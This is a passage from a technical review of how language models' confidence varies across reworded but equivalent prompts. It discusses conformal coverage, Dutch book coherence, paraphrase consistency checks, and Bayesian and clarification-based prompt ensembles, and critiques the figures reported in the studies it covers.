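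Models with stronger cycles also tended to preserve meaning better, so a rephraser can be better at preserving meaning but further from closedness. However, Wang and colleagues kept the most probable of ten candidates in each round, which probably strengthened the cycles. Xin and colleagues sample words more randomly, so their rephrasings may be closer to closedness.

### A bound for imperfect closedness

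Xin and colleagues also derive a bound for rephrasers that are only approximately closed. It uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Suppose that the distance between T(· | x′) and T(· | x) is at most ε on average, and that the method uses *m* rephrasings. Then

|coverage for reworded test questions − coverage for original ones| ≤ mε

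The factor *m* appears because each rephrasing can add up to ε to the difference between the two sets of rephrasings. With six rephrasings, ε must be below 0.0017 to guarantee that coverage changes by less than one percentage point.

This requirement is very strict. Suppose a question has ten good wordings, and a rephraser chooses at random among the nine that differ from its input. Any two wordings then share eight of their nine possible rephrasings, so ε is 1/9, and the bound allows coverage to fall by up to 67 percentage points. The actual change would probably be small, because the scores come from almost the same wordings in both cases.

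### Coverage and set size on seven datasets

The experiments used 10,000 questions from each of seven datasets: 4,000 to train the classifier, 3,000 for calibration and 3,000 for testing. Every question had six options, including "I don't know" and "None of the above". The target was 90 percent coverage. Each cell shows coverage in percent, followed by the average number of answers in a set. The first three columns of results are for the classifier with the mean score. For comparison, the last column shows results from the language model's own probabilities, averaged over the six rephrasings, without the classifier.

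| Dataset | Normal | Fully reworded | Semi-reworded | Semi-reworded, no classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 90.9 / 2.05 | 89.9 / 2.19 | 92.1 / 2.26 | 84.8 / 2.21 |
| CosmosQA (reading) | 91.3 / 1.25 | 91.5 / 1.25 | 92.2 / 1.31 | 87.9 / 1.53 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 90.5 / 1.44 | 90.2 / 1.37 | 93.2 / 1.56 | 87.3 / 1.60 |
| HaluDial (dialogue) | 92.7 / 1.55 | 90.4 / 1.36 | 95.9 / 1.70 | 86.2 / 2.72 |
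| HaluSum (summaries) | 95.1 / 1.00 | 90.5 / 1.08 | 94.2 / 1.00 | 88.2 / 2.49 |
| MedMCQA (medicine) | 90.0 / 2.23 | 89.9 / 2.17 | 89.6 / 2.02 | 86.4 / 2.34 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 91.7 / 3.34 | 90.5 / 3.52 | 90.8 / 3.52 | 81.8 / 3.72 |

The theory predicts coverage near 90 percent in the first two settings. HaluSum's coverage is well above that in the normal setting because the classifier's top answer alone is right about 94 percent of the time, and the method never returns an empty set.

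The paper's semi-reworded results are inconsistent on two datasets. The table lists the method's coverage as 92.1 percent on MMLU and 95.9 percent on HaluDial, but elsewhere the paper reports averages over three runs of 85.5 and 87.6 percent, and another single run with 87.1 and 89.7 percent. It is therefore unclear whether the method maintains its coverage on these datasets.

The results without the classifier are evidence that the rephrasings were not closed. The proof applies to any score calculated only from the rephrasings, so this simpler score should also have kept its coverage if the rephraser had been closed. Its coverage was 88.8 to 91.3 percent in the normal and fully reworded settings, but only 81.8 to 88.2 percent in the semi-reworded one. With 3,000 test questions, most of these shortfalls are too large to be due to chance.

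One likely reason is that the experiments used two different rephrasers. The program that reworded the test questions used different prompts, a lower temperature and stricter filters than the one that wrote the six rephrasings. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that neither their theorem nor their bound shows that this combination satisfies the assumption. Where the full method kept its coverage, it probably did so because the classifier was less sensitive to wording.

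### What the classifier contributes

The researchers also added the parts of the method one at a time. The table gives averages over the five non-medical datasets and three runs in the semi-reworded setting. The last column shows how many answers, on average, enter or leave the set when a question is reworded.

| Source of the probabilities | Wordings averaged | Coverage | Set size | Answers that change |
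|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 1 | 91.4% | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Language model | 6 | 86.1% | 2.04 | 0.58 |
| Classifier trained on original questions | 1 | 89.6% | 1.37 | 0.20 |
| Classifier trained on originals and rephrasings | 1 | 90.0% | 1.36 | 0.20 |
| Classifier trained on originals and rephrasings | 6 | 89.8% | 1.33 | 0.17 |

The full method reduces the average set from 2.89 to 1.33 answers. A classifier that uses no rephrasings achieves 97 percent of that reduction. Xin and colleagues also credit the classifier with most of the improvement. The classifier learns from thousands of labelled questions and is often much more accurate than the language model's own probabilities. On HaluSum, for example, accuracy rose from 60 to 94 percent.

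Averaging over six wordings mainly makes the sets more stable. With the same classifier, 16 percent fewer answers changed after averaging, but with the language model's own probabilities, averaging made the sets less stable. The full method took 23 to 83 times as long as running the language model once on the original question, mostly because of the time spent writing the rephrasings.

### Score shift and paraphrase quality

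To measure the effect of rewording directly, Xin and colleagues kept the classifier and threshold fixed and scored the same test questions before and after rewording. They compared the two distributions of the right answers' scores using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest difference between the two distributions in the share of scores below any given value.

| Dataset | Largest gap at any score | Change in coverage, percentage points |
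|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.059 | −4.5 |
| CosmosQA | 0.052 | −1.1 |
| HellaSwag | 0.084 | −0.5 |
| HaluDial | 0.135 | −2.7 |
| HaluSum | 0.085 | +2.9 |

The scores shifted most on HaluDial, but coverage fell most on MMLU. Only scores that cross the threshold affect coverage, so a rephraser can be far from closed and still reduce coverage only slightly. A user who cares only about coverage can therefore check the scores near the threshold instead of comparing samples of text, but this check requires reworded questions with known answers.

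Xin and colleagues checked the quality of the paraphrases with an embedding model and two measures of shared words and phrases. For rephrasings by Qwen3-8B, the average embedding similarity to the original was 0.81 to 0.87 on CosmosQA and MedMCQA, but only 0.54 to 0.59 on HellaSwag. Rephrasings by Llama 3.1 8B, the other rephraser tested, scored as low as 0.37 on HellaSwag. They conclude that the rephrasings largely preserve the meaning and attribute the low HellaSwag scores to the dataset's longer contexts, although the prompt for the six rephrasings left out the context and the answer options.

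Similarity scores can miss a changed detail, and the program that reworded the test questions could have removed details. It kept only the first sentence ending in a question mark, and if the result failed its checks, it requested a version of at most 20 words. A long medical question could lose a symptom this way, which might change the right answer, but the experiment would still use the answer to the original question.

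## Equal confidence in equivalent questions as a rule of rational belief

Philosophers of probability assume that two statements are equivalent and ask how confident a rational person should be in each. The standard answer is that the person must give both the same probability. If this rule applies to language models, any difference in confidence between equivalent prompts is an error.

### The betting argument

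The rule follows from the laws of probability. If statements A and B are true in exactly the same situations, then exactly one of A and "not B" is true in every situation, so P(A) + P(not B) = 1. Since P(B) + P(not B) = 1 as well, P(A) = P(B).

The best-known defence of these laws is the Dutch book argument, which goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that the argument treats a degree of belief as a price. Someone who gives a statement a probability of 0.7 should be willing to buy or sell, for 70 cents, a bet that pays a dollar if the statement is true.

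Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.7 to "Campbell-Bannerman succeeded Balfour" and 0.5 to "Balfour's successor was Campbell-Bannerman". A bookmaker sells them a bet on the first statement for 70 cents and buys from them a bet on the second for 50 cents. These are the person's results in dollars:

| First statement | Second statement | First bet | Second bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.30 | −0.50 | −0.20 |
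| False | False | −0.70 | +0.50 | −0.20 |
| True | False | +0.30 | +0.50 | +0.80 |
| False | True | −0.70 | −0.50 | −1.20 |

The statements are equivalent, so only the first two rows are possible, and the person loses 20 cents either way. If one statement could be true without the other, the third row would also be possible and the loss would no longer be certain. The argument therefore depends on equivalence as much as the BayesPE bound does.

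The argument is weak as practical advice. The person can refuse to bet, and a bookmaker who took the opposite side of both bets would give them a certain gain. The argument also depends on what *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) calls the Package Principle, that a fair price for several bets together is the sum of their separate prices. In a counterexample from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone with four dollars who needs two for the bus might accept either of two bets that cost two dollars each, but not both.

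Many philosophers therefore see the loss as only a sign of a deeper inconsistency. Ramsey wrote that the choices of someone who broke the laws would "depend on the precise form in which the options were offered". The person in the example values the same bet at 70 cents under one description and 50 cents under another.

### Framing effects in people

People's choices often depend on how equivalent options are described. In a 1981 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. When the options were described by lives saved, 72 percent preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. Only 22 percent of another group preferred the certain option when it was described as 400 people dying.

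Another of their problems resembles a Dutch book. It asked people to make two choices:

- a certain gain of $240, or a 25 percent chance of gaining $1,000
- a certain loss of $750, or a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000

Most people (73 percent) took the certain gain and the risky loss. Together, these give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The two rejected options together give a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether the person wins or loses. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined options to another group, everyone chose the better one.

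Tversky and Kahneman (1986) called the principle that equivalent descriptions should lead to the same choice "invariance". They considered it essential to rational choice, but found that people follow it reliably only when the equivalence is obvious.

These experiments are about choices, so they are only indirect evidence about degrees of belief. Some critics also doubt that the two descriptions of the disease are equivalent. A reader could take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. The certain option would then be better in the first version than in the second, so preferring it only in the first would be reasonable.

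### When a rational person does not know that two statements are equivalent

The philosopher Gottlob Frege pointed out in 1892 that "the morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, which astronomers had to discover. Someone who doesn't know this could have good reasons to give a probability of 0.7 to "The morning star has an atmosphere" and 0.5 to "The evening star has an atmosphere". A bookmaker who knows astronomy could use $1 bets on the two sentences to take 20 cents from this person for certain, even though there is nothing wrong with the person's reasoning.

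Fermat's Last Theorem is a similar case. It is a necessary truth, so on a strict version of the laws of probability its probability must be 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that someone who has no idea whether a statement is a logical truth may be more reasonable in giving it a probability of 0.5 than in being certain of it.

There are several replies to this objection:

- **The rule applies only to ideal thinkers**, who know every necessary truth. This saves the rule, but then it does not say how a person with limited knowledge should reason.
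- **Coherence is one ideal among several.** Someone with limited time may do best to leave some inconsistencies unresolved.
- **The two sentences express different thoughts.** This was Frege's own view. The person then breaks no rule, but equivalence becomes a much stricter relation.
- **The source of the loss matters.** In some cases, a bookmaker can find the losing bets just by examining the person's beliefs. In Frege's case, the bookmaker has to know a fact that the person does not.

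The laws also come in different strengths. The weakest version requires certainty only about truths of propositional logic, such as "it is raining or it is not raining". Under that version, someone can give different probabilities to "Doctors are happy" and "Physicians are happy" without breaking any law. The rule covers synonyms only if the laws also require certainty about truths that depend on the meanings of words.

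The first reply fits prompt ensembles best, because the error-free model in Equation 7 is a kind of ideal thinker, one who knows that both names refer to Venus. So if an actual model gives different answers about the morning star and the evening star, at least one answer contains an error, even if a rational person with the same information would have answered the same way. Users need to know about such errors, since a missing fact is a good reason not to trust an answer.

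But the disagreement does not show which fact is missing. The model may have little information about the atmosphere of Venus, or it may not connect the two names. One could ask the model whether the two questions are equivalent. If it answers yes and still gives them different probabilities, its answers conflict. But like the people in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, it may recognise the equivalence only when it is given both versions together.

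### Confidence defined over classes of prompts

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, build the rule into their definition of confidence. They group equivalent prompts into a class [x] and equivalent answers into a class [y], and define confidence as

c([x], [y]) = P(the correct answer to [x] is [y])

The definition refers to the class rather than any particular wording, so equivalent prompts automatically have the same confidence. Matta and colleagues use the definition as an ideal and test how far a model's measured confidence departs from it, without assuming that the model has such beliefs. The definition takes the classes as given, so it does not help decide which prompts are equivalent.

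They tested a Qwen reasoning model on 1,500 facts, with two wordings of each from an existing collection of paraphrases. One of their measures was sampled confidence. The model answered each wording 16 times, a judge model grouped the answers by meaning, and the confidence was the share of answers in the largest group. Another was stated confidence, the probability the model gave that its answer was correct. The AUROC figures in the table come from a different set of factual questions.

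| Measure | Average gap between wordings | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled confidence | 0.163 | 0.825 |
| Stated confidence | 0.025 | 0.559 |

Stated confidence hardly changed with the wording because it was nearly always close to certainty. It was also barely better than chance at identifying wrong answers. Judged only by the rule of equal confidence, stated confidence still looks much better than the more useful measure.

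### How much of the gap is noise

Sixteen answers give only a rough estimate of how often a model would give a particular answer. If the true rate is 0.5, two independent sets of 16 answers to the same wording differ by 0.14 on average. (This is also the probability of getting exactly 16 heads in 32 tosses of a coin.) The noise is smaller when the model nearly always gives the same answer:

| True rate under both wordings | Average gap between two sets of 16 |
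|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 |
| 1.0 | 0 |

These figures are for the share of one particular answer. If the model has only two possible answers and the researcher instead uses the share of the more common one, the average gap at a true rate of 0.5 is 0.08.

The observed gap of 0.163 is larger than any figure in the table, so at least some of it is probably due to the wording. But subtracting 0.14 wouldn't show how much, because noise adds less to the observed gap when the true gap is larger. For example, if the true rates for two wordings were 0.6 and 0.4, the average observed gap would be about 0.22, only slightly more than the true gap of 0.2. A proper baseline would compare two sets of answers to the same wording, for the same facts and the same model.

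Matta and colleagues attribute the gap partly to independent sampling but argue that noise alone can't explain such differences. In tests of six models, the average spread in confidence between wordings rose from 0.438 to 0.508 when they increased the number of answers from 4 to 16. If the spread were only noise, it should have fallen by about half.

This is good evidence that the wording matters, although the rise may be due to how confidence is measured. With four answers, the largest group's share is at least 0.25, even if the model answers differently every time. With 16, it can be as low as 0.06. More answers therefore make it easier to detect very low confidence under one of the wordings.

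The sampling temperature also affects the gap. Matta and colleagues used 0.5, which makes likely words even more likely. For a choice between two one-word answers, this temperature squares the odds, so probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5 become 0.84 and 0.5. A gap of 0.2 in the model's own probabilities would appear as 0.34 in the sampled answers.

### Model size

Matta and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. The figures below are the average spread in confidence across the wordings of a fact.

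| Model | Sampled confidence | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.252 | 0.207 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.280 | 0.545 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.498 | 0.314 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.625 | 0.642 |
| Gemma 3n, about 4B | 0.677 | 0.123 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.541 | 0.170 |

The paper contradicts itself about how model size affects sensitivity to wording. Its results section says smaller models are more sensitive, while its discussion says sensitivity increases with size among the Llama models. The figures for sampled confidence support the discussion, but the two Gemma models show the opposite trend. A small model that gives scattered answers to every wording has low confidence throughout, which leaves little room for a gap between wordings. This could explain the Llama results.

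These spreads are not comparable with the gap of 0.163. The comparison probably used a sample described in an appendix, which has 35 facts with about six wordings each. If the spread is the difference between the highest and lowest of six values, noise alone would produce a spread of about 0.3 at a true rate of 0.5. The figures for the two smallest Llama models are below that.

### Betting against a forecaster

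*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses the betting argument to score language models that predict future events. Such a score suits long-range forecasts, because the correct answers may not be available for years.

They treat the model's probabilities as prices in a market. If the prices never changed, a trader could repeat the bets in the first table and make an unlimited profit. In their market, prices move as the trader buys and sells, which limits the profit. For equivalent questions with probabilities *p* and *q*, the trader does best by moving both prices to the same value, and is then certain to make

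profit = −2 log(√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)))

If two equivalent questions get probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, the trader moves both prices to 0.604 and makes 0.043 whether the event happens or not. Paleka and colleagues count a pair as inconsistent if the profit is at least 0.01, which is roughly the profit for 0.5 and 0.6. The score is stricter near zero and one, so 0.01 and 0.05 also count as inconsistent, with a profit of 0.016.

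Half of this profit, or the profit per question, equals the disagreement term for NLL when a prompt ensemble uses a geometric average. If the questions are equivalent, it is therefore a lower bound on the avoidable part of the model's average NLL. Unlike the BayesPE bound, this bound stays informative when the error-free model is certain of the answer.

OpenAI's o1-mini failed between 53 and 61 percent of the paraphrase checks, depending on the set of questions and the measure. The lower figures are for the betting score. The second measure allows for random variation, as if the model had estimated each probability by simulating the world 400 times. A difference between 0.7 and 0.5 is then 5.9 standard deviations, but with 16 simulations it would be 1.2. Paleka and colleagues chose 400 to make the two measures similarly strict. They did not estimate how much each model's forecasts vary when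 the question stays the same, so some of the failures may be noise, as with sampled confidence.

Some may also be due to faulty paraphrases. GPT-4o wrote the reworded questions, including the detailed rules for deciding the outcome, and a language model checked them. Even the original questions can be unclear. One of the paper's examples is titled "Will SpaceX land people on Mars before 2030?", but its rules also count a landing during 2030. A rewording that resolved this conflict could easily change the question's meaning.

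When Paleka and colleagues combined GPT-4o-mini's forecasts for a question and its paraphrase using the trader's common price, the forecasts became more consistent across paraphrases but not reliably more accurate. Across models, the correlation between paraphrase scores and the Brier score, a measure of forecast accuracy, was about 0.6 for questions from forecasting websites but only 0.13 to 0.24 for questions based on news articles.

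### Rewording only the instruction

*Calibration Is Not Enough* reports much more stable confidence. It kept each question fixed and used ten versions of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". Its robustness score is 1 minus the average standard deviation of confidence across the versions. Ten methods of measuring confidence scored between 0.86 and 0.99 on four sets of questions.

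These results are closer to those of Matta and colleagues than they look. The standard deviation of two values is half the gap between them, so a typical gap of 0.163 corresponds to a robustness of about 0.92, and a gap of 0.025 to about 0.99. The test in *Calibration Is Not Enough* is also easier, because it changes only the instruction and leaves out every version that changed the meaning of the answer. This excluded between 12 and 36 percent of versions, depending on the questions. A prompt ensemble would count those changed answers as disagreement.

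High averages can also hide extreme cases. When asked which electrode is the site of oxidation, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters correctly answered "the anode" under all ten instructions. But when asked whether this answer was true, it gave "true" a probability of 1.00 under five of them and 0.00 under the other five.

The paper found that robustness improved mildly with model size, but the trend varied between model families and methods. It did not test sampled confidence, so it cannot settle the contradictory results for the Llama and Gemma models.

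### Consistent confidence without information

Paleka and colleagues point out that a model that always answers 50 percent passes every paraphrase check. A less obvious case is a method that bases its confidence only on the question. *Calibration Is Not Enough* simulated one that was given the difficulty of each question but did not use the answer. Its ECE was 0.01 and its AUROC 0.83, although it assigned equal confidence to right and wrong answers to the same question. The paper therefore also measures whether confidence changes when the meaning of the answer changes. On this measure, where higher is better, the real methods scored only 0.00 to 0.28.

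Other laws of probability can expose some of these failures. If a question has two steps, the probability of getting both right should equal the probability of getting the first right times the probability of then getting the second right. A model that always states 50 percent confidence fails this test, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25. A model that always states 100 percent passes it, because 1 × 1 is 1, but fails a different test, since the probabilities of incompatible answers can't add up to more than 1. When Matta and colleagues added up the Qwen model's stated confidence in its different answers to the same question, the total averaged about 6.

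## Ensembles that relax or drop the assumption

BayesPE uses semantic equivalence, in the sense of Equation 7, to determine which prompts may enter the ensemble and to attribute disagreement between them to model error. Other methods rely on it less. Textual Bayes uses labelled examples to determine which prompts are acceptable. A version of BayesPE for images gives the prompts different weights for different inputs, and input clarification ensembling deliberately changes the prompt's meaning.

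### Searching for prompts with Textual Bayes

Ross, Vouitsis and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Bayes*, treat the prompt as a parameter of a statistical model, like the slope of a line fitted to data. Given labelled examples D, Bayes' rule gives each prompt θ a probability:

p(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) p(D | θ)

BayesPE applies the same rule to a short list of prompts. Textual Bayes applies it to all possible texts.

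The user describes a good prompt, including details such as the purpose of the task and the format of the answer. A language model writes a prompt to match this description, and the prior p(θ) is the probability that it would write θ. The likelihood p(D | θ) is the probability of the correct answers to the labelled examples under θ.

Nobody can calculate these numbers for every text, so Ross and colleagues use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way of drawing samples from a distribution that is too large to list:

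1. Start with a simple prompt: "Answer the question. Think step-by-step."
2. Have TextGrad, an existing prompt optimiser, criticise and revise the current prompt θ. Call the revision θ′.
3. Multiply three ratios: the prior of θ′ to that of θ, the likelihood of θ′ to that of θ, and the probability of revising θ′ into θ to that of revising θ into θ′.
4. If the product is at least 1, accept θ′. Otherwise, accept it with a probability equal to the product, and keep θ if it fails.
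5. Repeat, discard the earliest prompts and keep one at regular intervals after that.

Suppose a revision makes the correct answers three times as probable but has half the prior probability, and the optimiser is 2.5 times as likely to make this revision as to reverse it. The product is 3 × 0.5 × (1/2.5) = 0.6, so the algorithm accepts the revision 60 percent of the time.

The experiments kept ten prompts. The model answers each new question once per prompt, and its confidence is the share of answers in the largest group with the same meaning. All prompts count equally because the search already visits better prompts more often.

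The search is approximate. To save time, each step estimates the likelihood from a single random example and raises the result to a power that the researchers tuned for each dataset. If the correct answer to that example has a probability of 0.50 under the current prompt and 0.45 under the revision, the likelihood ratio is 0.35 with a power of 10 and 0.00003 with a power of 100, both of which the researchers used. A different example could favour the revision just as strongly. The probabilities also came from a model based on Llama 3.1 rather than the GPT models that answered the questions, so the search may have favoured prompts that suited the Llama-based model instead.

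### How well it worked

Ross and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 30 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and on 100 factual questions from SimpleQA. They tested GPT-4o-mini on 100 questions about scientific papers from QASPER. Every method produced ten answers per question. The figures are percentages, averaged over ten runs.

| Source of the ten answers | AIME accuracy | AIME ECE | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA ECE | QASPER accuracy | QASPER ECE |
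|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases of the question | 12.6 | 21.1 | 43.7 | 18.7 | 43.7 | 28.5 |
| Added system messages, such as "you are a nice assistant" | 7.2 | 19.7 | 47.3 | 18.4 | 59.7 | 23.9 |
| Starting prompt, repeated | 9.0 | 31.5 | 47.8 | 18.0 | 56.5 | 26.2 |
| Final TextGrad prompt, repeated | 11.9 | 27.4 | 46.6 | 17.7 | 58.8 | 21.6 |
| Textual Bayes | 15.0 | 22.0 | 48.6 | 15.4 | 60.9 | 17.7 |

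Textual Bayes had the highest accuracy on all three datasets and the lowest ECE on two. Some of the differences are small, such as its lead over paraphrasing on AIME, which is less than one problem out of 30. The clearest gain is in calibration on QASPER, where paraphrasing the question did worst on both measures.

The comparison does not show how much the acceptance rule contributed. The TextGrad baseline runs one prompt ten times, whereas Textual Bayes runs ten prompts once each, so the variety of prompts could explain part of the gain. A fairer baseline would run ten successive TextGrad prompts without the acceptance step. Ross and colleagues also did not compare their method with BayesPE.

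They also used the search to choose prompts for writing biographies, for which they had no correct texts. They replaced the posterior with a score for how well supported a biography's claims appeared. A separate procedure then removed doubtful claims until the rest met a target for factual accuracy. This procedure removed fewer claims with the sampled prompts than with a single fixed prompt.

### What labelled examples cannot replace

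Textual Bayes selects prompts using a prior and labelled examples. As in BayesPE, prompts that elicit wrong labels have less influence. The user can also write a prior that requires every prompt to keep the meaning of an original prompt, but this again relies on a language model following that instruction.

Zhou and Ou (2026), in *BayesPO*, also sample prompts from a posterior, but their prior favours only fluency. A fluent prompt can describe any task, so only the examples exclude prompts with the wrong meaning. Zhou and Ou found that their search may overfit when there are few examples.

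Neither the prior nor the data can justify treating disagreement as the model's error. Suppose two prompts contain different questions, and the model correctly gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The disagreement is 0.102, as in the earlier example. If the user's task is the first question, the errors on that task are 0 and 0.511, which average 0.255. Disagreement is still a lower bound on this average, because the identity behind the BayesPE bound holds for any single target. But better training would not reduce the average error, since the model already answers both prompts correctly. To reduce it, the user would have to change the second prompt.

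Textual Bayes generates one answer per prompt, so a user cannot calculate the disagreement between prompts. Two answers may differ because of the prompts or because of random word choice.

The loss may not have mattered much in these experiments, because the search changed general instructions but not the question. An error-free model would solve a mathematics problem correctly whether or not the prompt told it to consider each option. Instructions matter more when a passage does not contain the answer, as in some of the QASPER tests, because one prompt may tell the model to decline and another to give its best guess.

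Another problem is that one of the paper's own examples uses an ambiguous question. A passage describes 85.4 million tweets, of which people labelled 24,802, and the question is "How long is their dataset?" The official answer is 85.4 million. Textual Bayes gave this answer six times out of ten and 24,802 four times, while TextGrad gave 24,802 nine times. Ross and colleagues present the Textual Bayes split as better calibration, but it may reflect the question's ambiguity, since both numbers are reasonable answers.

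### Prompt weights that depend on the image

*Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles* assumes that prompts are equivalent, but not that each prompt is equally useful for every input. GPT-4o receives two images made from the same caption and must choose the one people preferred. The method, MMB, uses 5, 10 or 20 prompts from a pool of 100 instructions.

The paper calls the pool "diverse and semantically equivalent". The researchers built it from handwritten definitions, templates and rephrasings from a language model. Some instructions give the model a role, such as landscape artist or photographer. Others reverse the order of the inputs or label the options with numbers instead of letters.

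Read literally, the roles are not equivalent, because a photographer might prefer the sharper of two images and a landscape artist the better composed one. If each role is just a way of predicting what the human raters chose, the instructions are equivalent only in the looser sense that they serve the same task.

MMB uses an embedding model to sort images into groups and gives each group its own prompt weights. If an image belongs partly to several groups, its prediction uses a mixture of their weights. Within each group, MMB spreads the weights more evenly across prompts than BayesPE does, because it uses each prompt's average log-likelihood instead of the total. Labelled pairs that belong more strongly to the group count more in that average.

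The results below are for HPSv2, a collection of human preferences between images, with 20 labelled pairs:

| Method | ECE, 5 prompts | ECE, 10 prompts | ECE, 20 prompts | NLL, 10 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random prompt | 0.243 | 0.260 | 0.270 | 1.002 |
| Best single prompt | 0.130 | 0.127 | 0.126 | 0.618 |
| Equal weights | 0.155 | 0.142 | 0.133 | 0.473 |
| BayesPE | 0.120 | 0.114 | 0.114 | 0.547 |
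| MMB | 0.108 | 0.091 | 0.080 | 0.430 |

With ten prompts, MMB's ECE was 36 percent lower than equal weighting's and 20 percent lower than BayesPE's. BayesPE had a lower ECE than equal weighting but a higher NLL, perhaps because it put too much weight on a few prompts that were sometimes confidently wrong.

Equal weights did better in another test, which paired images on the assumption that neither was better, so the ideal confidence was 50 percent. With ten prompts and 20 labelled pairs, average confidence was 66 percent with equal weights, 71 percent with MMB, 72 percent with BayesPE and 84 percent with a random prompt.

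### Unequal prompts or an unequal model

As with BayesPE, unequal weights do not show whether the prompts differ in meaning or the model's errors vary with their wording. A landscape prompt may get more weight for landscapes because the prompts have different correct answers, or because GPT-4o makes fewer mistakes about landscapes when told to act as a landscape artist.

It is unclear whether the best weights depend much on the image, since changing the number of groups from 4 to 64 left ECE at 0.090 or 0.091. The paper does not report a test with a single group, which would show how much of the improvement comes from grouping and how much from spreading the weights more evenly. It describes the single-group version as identical to BayesPE, but the printed formula gives more even weights than BayesPE's. The formula also conflicts with the paper's statement that each group would converge on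 its best prompt with unlimited labelled data, because the average log-likelihood settles at a fixed value as data accumulate, and so do the weights.

The paper's evidence that roles match images is a selection of examples. The landscape artist prompt had the highest weight for a group of fields and skies, and the graphic designer prompt had the highest weight for pictures of space. These examples come from a run with 64 groups and 200 labelled pairs, about three pairs per group, so which prompt had the highest weight could be due to chance. In other groups, the prompts had almost equal weights.

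To help settle whether the prompts are interchangeable, researchers could ask one group of human raters to judge as photographers and another to judge as landscape artists. If the groups' preferences differed more than those of two groups given the same instruction, the prompts would not be equivalent. If the preferences matched, unequal weights would more likely reflect the model's errors.

### Clarifications that change the question

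Hou and colleagues deliberately vary the meaning by adding clarifications to an ambiguous question. One of their examples, "What is the lowest # on the FM dial", does not specify a country. The FM band starts at about 88 megahertz in the United States and at 76 in Japan.

Two possible clarifications are "in the United States" and "in Japan". The table shows three imaginary models that choose between 88 and 76. The entropies are in bits.

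| What the model knows | Probability of "88", United States | Probability of "88", Japan | Total entropy | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries' values | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both values, but not which country has which | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the American value, which it gives for every country | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top two models have the same total entropy but need different remedies. One can give the correct value for either country, so the user only has to name the country. The other cannot match values to countries, so naming the country does not help and the user should look up the answer.

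In the bottom row, the method misses the question's ambiguity because the model gives one answer with complete confidence. Tang and colleagues therefore distinguish the number of correct answers a question has from the number a particular model produces. They found that larger, more capable models tend to produce more of the correct answers. Disagreement caused by ambiguity may therefore increase as models improve, whereas a user would expect model uncertainty to decrease.

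The method also depends on finding the relevant ambiguity. When Hou and colleagues tested it on AmbigQA, the AUROC for identifying ambiguous questions was 67.1 percent with clarifications from a small Llama model trained for the purpose, 71.7 percent with GPT-4's, and 89.8 percent with those supplied in the dataset. With GPT-4's clarifications, the average disagreement was 0.67 for ambiguous questions and 0.28 even for questions labelled as unambiguous. Random variation between answers, unnecessary clarifications or sensitivity to wording could all contribute to the 0.28.

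They also kept the question unchanged and varied only the worked examples in the prompt. Ambiguity should then raise the average entropy, but the average was 0.13 for both ambiguous and unambiguous questions.

Hou and colleagues tested whether uncertainty predicts mistakes, using rephrasings instead of clarifications. On Natural Questions, AUROC rose from 63.8 percent with repeated answers to the original question to 72.3 percent with rephrasings. On GSM8K, it rose from 88.2 to 89.7 percent. The test used total entropy, which includes disagreement from both ambiguity and missing knowledge.

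### Separating ambiguity from missing knowledge

Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the average entropy in clarification ensembling measures model uncertainty only if all randomness in the correct answer comes from ambiguity. This average also does not detect errors that a model makes with complete confidence.

*Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) addresses this by running several models on the same clarifications. Disagreement between clarifications measures ambiguity, and disagreement between models measures missing knowledge. With the model that knows both countries' FM values and the one that gives the American value for every country, the average over both models and both clarifications gives "88" a probability of 0.75, so the total entropy is 0.81 bits. Of this, 0.50 comes from the clarifications and 0.31 from the difference between the models. The average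 entropy of each model's answer under each clarification is zero.

*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) instead infers the source of uncertainty from the answers to the original question. This needs no clarifications, but it can only use the possibilities that appear in those answers. With the model that always answers 88, this method would miss the ambiguity in the question.

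### Labelled data and the use of equivalent prompts

The methods need different kinds of labelled data, and equivalent prompts remain useful with each of them:

| Method | Labelled data | What equivalent prompts would add |
|---|---|---|
| Textual Bayes | Questions with correct answers, or a substitute score | Disagreement that the user can attribute to the model |
| MMB | 5 to 50 image pairs with human preferences, plus at least 1,024 unlabelled images | Assurance that unequal weights come from the model's errors |
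| Clarification ensembling | For AmbigQA, ambiguous questions with known clarifications, to guide or train the model that writes new ones | A measure of the model's errors once the question is clear |

Prompts don't have to be strictly equivalent if the user only wants accurate confidence estimates and has enough representative labelled data to check them. Without such data, a user who wants to interpret disagreement between the prompts' answers as model error has to rely on the prompts being worded to mean the same thing.

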